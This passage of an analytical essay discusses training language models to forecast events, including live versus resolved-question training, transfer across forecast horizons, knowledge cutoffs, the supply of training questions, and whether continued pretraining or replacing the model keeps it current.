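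This evidence is encouraging but informal. Levy doesn't report the number of live questions or the scores with each set of tools. Prize money depends on luck and on the other entrants, and he doesn't report entering the untrained model for comparison, so the winnings don't measure how much the training helped. The test on past questions is also small, and because all 100 questions come from one season, their outcomes are not fully independent.

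Still, the results make it unlikely that a model trained on replayed tools fails outright on real ones. But the change from replayed to real tools was fairly mild, because the model could search and open pages in both settings. When Ye and colleagues gave search tools to a model that had trained only on fixed passages, it used them less than the untrained model did.

Levy is less positive about market prices as a reward. Training on them quickly improved forecasts for heavily traded questions, but the improvement transferred poorly to other types. He suspects that popular questions attract so much commentary that the model learns to find and repeat someone's forecast, which fails when nobody has published one. Another possible cause is a difference in base rates. A model that has learned the typical price of a Yes share on popular questions will be wrong on other types if their Yes rate is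 higher or lower. Levy could separate the two explanations by applying the base-rate correction and checking whether the poor transfer remains.

The two versions that seemed to transfer best had trained on a wide variety of questions, including some about personal decisions and whether the person would regret them. They were also the latest versions and had received the most training, so variety may not be the only reason they transferred better.

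### From tomorrow to next year

FutureWorld uses questions about the next day so that rewards arrive quickly. Its users may want forecasts about the next election or the next decade, and forecasting habits that work a day ahead can fail badly a year ahead.

Suppose a government has a 1% chance of falling on any given day. The right forecast for tomorrow is 1%, and a model trained on many such questions learns that governments almost never fall. Over 90 days, however, the chance is

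1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%,

and over a year it is 97%. A model that raised its forecast only to 5% for the 90-day question would add 0.30 to its expected Brier score, more than always answering 50% costs in total. Next-day questions also reward looking up the latest figure, whereas a question about next year may depend more on election calendars, budgets and how often similar plans have succeeded.

In *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) study this mismatch mathematically, but for a different kind of model, one that predicts a physical or other dynamical system step by step, using each prediction as input for the next. They prove that the best solutions for long horizons also work well for short ones, while the best solutions for short horizons give worse long-range predictions. They also prove that training gets harder as the horizon grows, because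 the error changes more erratically as the model's weights change.

The analogy only loosely supports training on long horizons. A language model doesn't usually forecast an election by simulating every day until the vote, so small errors needn't build up in the same way. Long horizons are instead hard for it mainly because rewards arrive late and more chance events occur between the forecast and the outcome.

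The experiments with language models don't show whether training on short horizons transfers to long ones. Training on several dates per event helped Ye and colleagues' model most with distant events, but the single-date model had also seen a mix of early and late dates, so the comparison measures the value of extra dates rather than transfer. *Future-as-Label* doesn't test transfer either, because Turtel and colleagues mixed horizons within every batch of 32 events.

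To measure transfer between horizons directly, a developer could train two models on the same events, one with forecast dates one day before resolution and the other with dates 60 days before. The developer would then test both models at both horizons. The experiment could be quick with retrodiction, since the developer chooses the forecast dates.

Paleka and colleagues warn that training on resolved questions in date order can also teach mainly short-range forecasting. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date-ordered and shuffled training, but they compared the two on ordinary validation questions, not specifically on distant events.

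Retrodiction also limits the horizon of the training questions. If a model's knowledge ends on 31 December 2025 and the developer trains it in September 2026, the longest possible horizon is about eight months. Training on five-year questions would require a model with a much older cutoff.

### Following the world or fitting the latest week

Han and colleagues argue that live training can keep a model up to date as the world changes. Some evidence about language models in general favours recent data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the vocabulary, topics, grammar and meaning of text shift systematically over time in three popular collections of pretraining data. Models generalized best when the training and test data came from adjacent periods. The same may hold for forecasting, although predicting events is a different task from predicting text.

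A model trained on older questions could misjudge progress in AI itself. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Some experts he cites doubt that there is anything unusual to explain. But if progress has sped up, a model that learned from 2024 how slowly technical milestones arrive will be too cautious, and training it on recent outcomes is the natural remedy.

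The trouble is that a recent week may also be an odd one. Suppose the true rate of Yes for some kind of event rises by half a percentage point a week, while chance events that affect many questions at once move each week's observed rate by about 5 points in either direction. A model that estimates next week's rate by averaging past weeks then makes these errors, in percentage points:

| Weeks averaged | Error from chance | Error from being out of date | Combined error |
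|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 26 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares. A month or two of data works best here. The best period would be shorter if change were faster and longer if the weekly shocks were bigger. Asking more questions in the same week wouldn't help, because the shocks affect them all together.

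In live training, the learning rate largely determines how long this memory is. Large updates on the latest outcomes can overwrite what the model learned earlier, while small updates make it average over a longer period but adapt slowly. A developer could also mix questions from earlier months into each day's batch.

Han and colleagues' results don't show whether their models became better at forecasting in general or learned about conditions at the time. All the checkpoints answered the same questions on the same day, when either kind of learning could have raised their scores. Testing the frozen checkpoints on new questions one month and three months later would help to separate the two. If the gain came from general skill, most of it should remain.

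A stronger test would be to train one copy of a model on questions from the latest eight days and another on the same number of questions spread over the previous eight months, with the same sources and horizons. If the first copy did better than the second only in the following week or two, its advantage would come from recent conditions, and the developer would have to keep training to preserve it.

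## Ageing world knowledge

A forecasting model draws on facts stored in its weights, habits of searching and judging, and facts it finds by searching when asked a question. Suppose a user asks in November 2026 whether the Harrow Bridge will close again before spring. A model with a knowledge cutoff of 31 December 2025 may know from its weights which contractor was doing the repairs. It may also check, out of habit, how often newly repaired bridges close again. But it can learn only by searching that the contractor went bankrupt in August 2026.

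Both training regimes renew the habits far more than the facts:

| | After resolved-question training | After live training |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the weights | Still end near the knowledge cutoff | Still end near the cutoff, with small exceptions |
| Habits of searching and judging | Reflect events between the cutoff and the training run | Reflect events up to the latest outcomes |
| Facts found by search | As recent as the search tool allows | As recent as the search tool allows |

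Outdated facts in the weights can do harm even when search works, because the model relies on them to choose its queries and interpret the results. If it assumes last year's finance minister is still in office, it may search for the wrong person. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that eight large models did much worse on medical questions that required the current conclusion, and often gave an outdated one. Their training text contained far more of the older literature, so models may barely learn of a change that happened shortly before their training cutoff.

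### The window between the cutoff and the training date

A clean resolved question must have a forecast date after the model's cutoff and a resolution before the training date. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that an older model therefore leaves more questions to train on, but a newer one is more capable and already knows more of the recent background.

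In a count published by Thinking Machines, Mantic found about 3,900 public numerical questions that met its standards and resolved in 2026 up to late November, or roughly 360 a month. At that rate, a model whose cutoff is two months old has about 700 clean questions, and one whose cutoff is a year old has about 4,300.

Long horizons shrink these numbers, because a question that resolved a week after the cutoff can't have a forecast date three months earlier. If r questions resolve each month, the cutoff is w months old and the developer wants horizons of at least h months, the supply is

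r × (w − h).

| Age of the cutoff | Any horizon | At least 1 month | At least 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 720 | 360 | 0 |
| 6 months | 2,160 | 1,800 | 1,080 |
| 12 months | 4,320 | 3,960 | 3,240 |

The last two columns assume that every question opened early enough, so the actual numbers are lower. By the earlier estimate, correcting an error of 5 percentage points on yes-or-no questions takes about 1,300 outcomes. Even 720 questions would be too few, and the developer has to keep some of them for testing.

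The newest models have had the least time since their cutoff for questions to resolve. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the model that Mantic trained came out on 5 November, 51 days after its cutoff. About 600 public questions that met Mantic's standard would have resolved in that time.

A developer with too few questions can wait for more. Each month adds about 360, but the model's knowledge also becomes a month older, and a better model may come out in the meantime.

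The developer can also choose an older model. Mantic used gpt-oss-120b for its first training run, which gave it a window of 17 months. Mantic's search agents supplied the recent facts, so the age of the weights mattered less. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the trained model without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools never reached the score that the untrained model had with them.

Another option is to generate questions from news. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write three questions from each of 248,321 articles, then kept 52,183 of the resulting 744,963. The final set has about 3,300 questions a month over 16 months, nine times Mantic's monthly public supply, though most have names or places as answers instead of numbers. Generating more questions from the same months doesn't lengthen the period they cover. A model trained on economic indicators during a boom may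 still fail in a downturn, as Lee and colleagues point out.

Finally, the developer can accept questions from before the cutoff, at the risk of rewarding recall. To reduce that risk, Lee and colleagues suggest asking about events that the model recalls poorly, for example by comparing two items. A model may be able to say that two films did well, but not which earned more in its first week. Asking the question without search would show whether the model can state the answer, but a partly memorised outcome could still influence its forecast.

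Lee and colleagues also suggest adding counterfactual events, whose outcomes differ from what really happened, so that the model has to rely on search and reasoning. But someone would have to write evidence to match the invented outcomes, and the model might learn how that writer invents evidence.

### What a live outcome can teach

Han and colleagues argue that live training keeps a model up to date. This is plausible for the model's habits, but the update can teach it few new facts.

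The outcome of a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, and less if one answer was likely from the start. If the chance of Yes was 10%, the outcome carries 0.47 bits on average. FutureWorld graded about 2,570 questions in eight days, so the outcomes contained at most about 2,570 bits, or 321 bytes, roughly the size of 50 words of plain text. Its four rollouts per question do not increase this amount.

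The model also reads a lot of news during those eight days, but FutureWorld doesn't train it to reproduce what it reads. Leaving out the clipping, the update tries to increase the sum of

A × log π(token | all earlier text),

where A is the rollout's advantage, π is the model's probability for a token, and the sum runs only over tokens that the model wrote. The search results count as earlier text. The update therefore changes how the model responds to an article, but doesn't directly make it more likely to recall the article later.

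Some facts could still get into the weights through the model's own writing. If a rollout's reasoning mentions that a central bank has a new governor, a positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that sentence in a similar context. The effect is weak for facts that every rollout mentions, because the four advantages on a question add up to zero and the pushes towards and away from the same statement roughly cancel. A fact that appears only in the better rollouts gets more reinforcement.

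Training can also teach the model recent facts through its search queries. The model writes its first query before it has read any news, so rewarding it for searching for the new governor by name could teach it the name. It could also learn about current conditions, such as how often central banks are now raising interest rates, without being able to cite any particular decision.

Questions that ask for a name can teach more than yes-or-no questions. If one rollout correctly answers who will become Ukraine's prime minister, the reward directly makes that name more likely. This works equally well with resolved and live questions, but in both cases GRPO can reinforce a name only if at least one rollout produced it. In pretraining, the model can learn the name from a text whether or not it would have guessed it.

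FutureWorld's updates are also small, because its learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is one millionth. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained models directly on recent web pages and found that the models learned little at the lowest learning rates. For Gemma-3-1B they tried nine rates, starting at one millionth, and scores on news questions peaked at 30 times that rate. The comparison is rough because the training objective was different, but it gives no reason to expect a model to learn much new knowledge from eight days of FutureWorld training.

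A direct test would be to question the model about recent facts, with search switched off, before and after live training. The tests by Han and colleagues can't show whether live training updates the knowledge stored in the weights, because their models had access to search. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a useful way to grade the answers. Models are asked who holds a certain office, and each answer is recorded as the current holder, a past holder or someone who never held it. If live training updated the stored knowledge, answers would shift from past holders to current ones.

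Few offices change hands in eight days, so the test would need other recent facts. With 400 questions, if 5% of the answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the net change would be about 1.1 percentage points. The developer should include facts that the training questions never touched on and facts from the week after training ended. If scores improved as much on the later facts as on the earlier ones, the improvement would come from better guessing rather than new knowledge.

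### How forecasts decline after the cutoff

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, made an early attempt to measure how forecasts decline with time. Their benchmark, Daily Oracle, has 31,510 questions that language models wrote from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. The models under test first answered without search. These are three models' accuracies on the multiple-choice questions, which have four options:

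| Model and cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |

Much of this decline occurs when models go from remembering answers to forecasting them. GPT-4 lost 10 points between 2022 and 2023, the period that included its cutoff, and another 5 the year after. Only GPT-3.5 has three full years of results after its cutoff, and its accuracy barely changed over them. On true-or-false questions it declined a little more, from 59.4% in 2022 to 56.1% in 2024. So the loss at the cutoff can be large while the later decline is slow, at least for a weak model.

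*Asking For An Old Friend* summarizes experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which newer models were more capable but often deteriorated faster on future-oriented tasks. This may be because they start with more detailed background knowledge, so more of it can go out of date.

Question dates also matter, independently of how a model ages. In Daily Oracle, all the models began to decline faster around September 2021, regardless of their cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contain too little text from after that date, but harder questions would have the same effect. In October 2024, they also switched the models that write the questions.

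*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* gives an example of scores that change for reasons other than age. Two versions of GPT-5.6 scored better on later news questions than on earlier ones, in a collection that ends long before the models' training text, in 2020. On a task about scientific citations, their scores fell over time.

The same paper isolates ageing better in an experiment with small models, each trained on web text from a single year. For a model trained on year s and tested on year t, the excess loss is

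ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L measures how badly the model predicts text. Subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year itself removes differences in how hard each year's text is. The excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the years, and it grew faster when the test year was later than the training year. There was no sudden drop after a particular number of years. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for forecasting with search.

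### How much search repairs

Dai and colleagues also gave models the five most relevant articles from before each question's resolution date. Recent articles helped, but performance still declined over time. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles that all predated its cutoff than with no articles.

Most models did worse on later questions even when they had read the article containing the answer, although accuracy approached 90%. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations were out of date. That would explain the decline, but so would questions becoming harder to interpret. All the models are now old, and they didn't do their own searches.

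In the more recent *WorldReasoner*, models averaged 58.7% accuracy without search and 68.8% with search limited to the forecast date. When the forecast date was one day before resolution, they reached 74.7%. Search therefore makes up for a good deal of missing knowledge, and access to later news helps further. Accuracy rose to 88.8% with the live web, but by then the web could contain the answers, so this gain doesn't show better forecasting.

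These figures show how much search helps models past their cutoff, but not how much of the damage from ageing it undoes. Measuring that would require testing models with older and newer cutoffs on the same questions with the same search tools. A later cutoff doesn't guarantee a better score. In Levy's experiment with news summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored worse than the trained Qwen models despite having a later cutoff.

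### Training on newer text

Continued pretraining adds facts directly, because the model learns to predict every word of the new text. Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining six open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages crawled after the models' cutoffs. They then tested the models on Daily Oracle without search and scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common answers equal weight.

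| Questions | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| About events before the original cutoff | 0.027 |
| About events after the original cutoff | 0.043 |
| From pages published after the last training text | 0.028 |

The last row matters most for forecasting, since no training page could have reported the answers to its questions. Five of the six models improved on those questions. But the average improvement was about the same as on questions from before the original cutoff, so extra training on any good educational text, even without new facts, might have helped as much. Öncel and colleagues attribute the improvement on older questions mainly to old pages that the crawler had saved again. Training the same models on an equal amount of older text would show how much the new facts contributed.

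The averages may also be slightly too high, because Öncel and colleagues tried several learning rates for each model and reported the best. When they repeated the training of two models, the scores after the cutoff changed by up to 0.015.

As the models learned new facts, they lost some old ones, with about 0.6 correct answers lost for each one gained across all the training runs. On multiple-choice questions from after its cutoff, for example, OLMo2-7B newly answered 11.8% correctly but got 6.0% wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original. The gains remained after supervised fine-tuning. Further training on preferences between answers helped one model and slightly hurt another.

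If a developer continues pretraining a forecaster on text up to yesterday before training it on resolved questions, the model may already have read the answers. The developer could end the new text in June and train on the roughly 1,800 questions of Mantic's standard from July to November. Live training avoids this compromise because its questions are still open, however recent the model's pretraining text is.

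Adapters, which are sets of weights added to a model, might offer another way to keep its knowledge current. Öncel and colleagues found that LoRA adapters absorbed new knowledge about as well as full training if the adapters were large enough. They mention that developers could merge several adapters. One could hold forecasting habits learned on clean questions, and another could hold the latest news. It is unclear whether the habits would still work after the merger.

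### Replacing the model

The alternative is to start again with a newer model, which has more recent knowledge and is usually more capable. The new model lacks the habits trained into the old one, so the developer has to repeat the forecasting training with newer questions. The automatic method of Chandak and colleagues can keep generating these questions from new articles.

Repeating the run with a new model needn't be difficult. In Thinking Machines Lab's recipe, a developer can replace Qwen3.8-27B with GLM-5.3 by changing the model's name and prompt settings. The documentation also recommends moving the date that separates training from validation to suit the new model's cutoff, and rechecking settings such as the learning rate. Since most of the improvement came in the first pass through the questions, a developer could halve the run with little loss.

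Money is also a small obstacle. According to *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a few thousand dollars of training improved forecasts more than the two years of general progress between GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That estimate is based on a test of 100 questions. If it is roughly right, a new model that hasn't been trained on forecasting may forecast worse than an old one that has, so a developer should switch only after training the new model.

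Live training can start on the day a new model comes out. If a developer had put Inkling 2 Small into FutureWorld on 5 November, the developer would have had about 6,000 graded questions by 24 November, the day Thinking Machines published Mantic's results. By then, only about 830 public questions that met Mantic's standard would have resolved since the model's cutoff. But most of the 6,000 would be next-day questions of the kind Mantic rejects. For questions with a three-month horizon, forecasts dated from the release onward would have no outcomes until February under either regime. Replaying questions from the day after the cutoff would bring the first outcome forward to mid-December.
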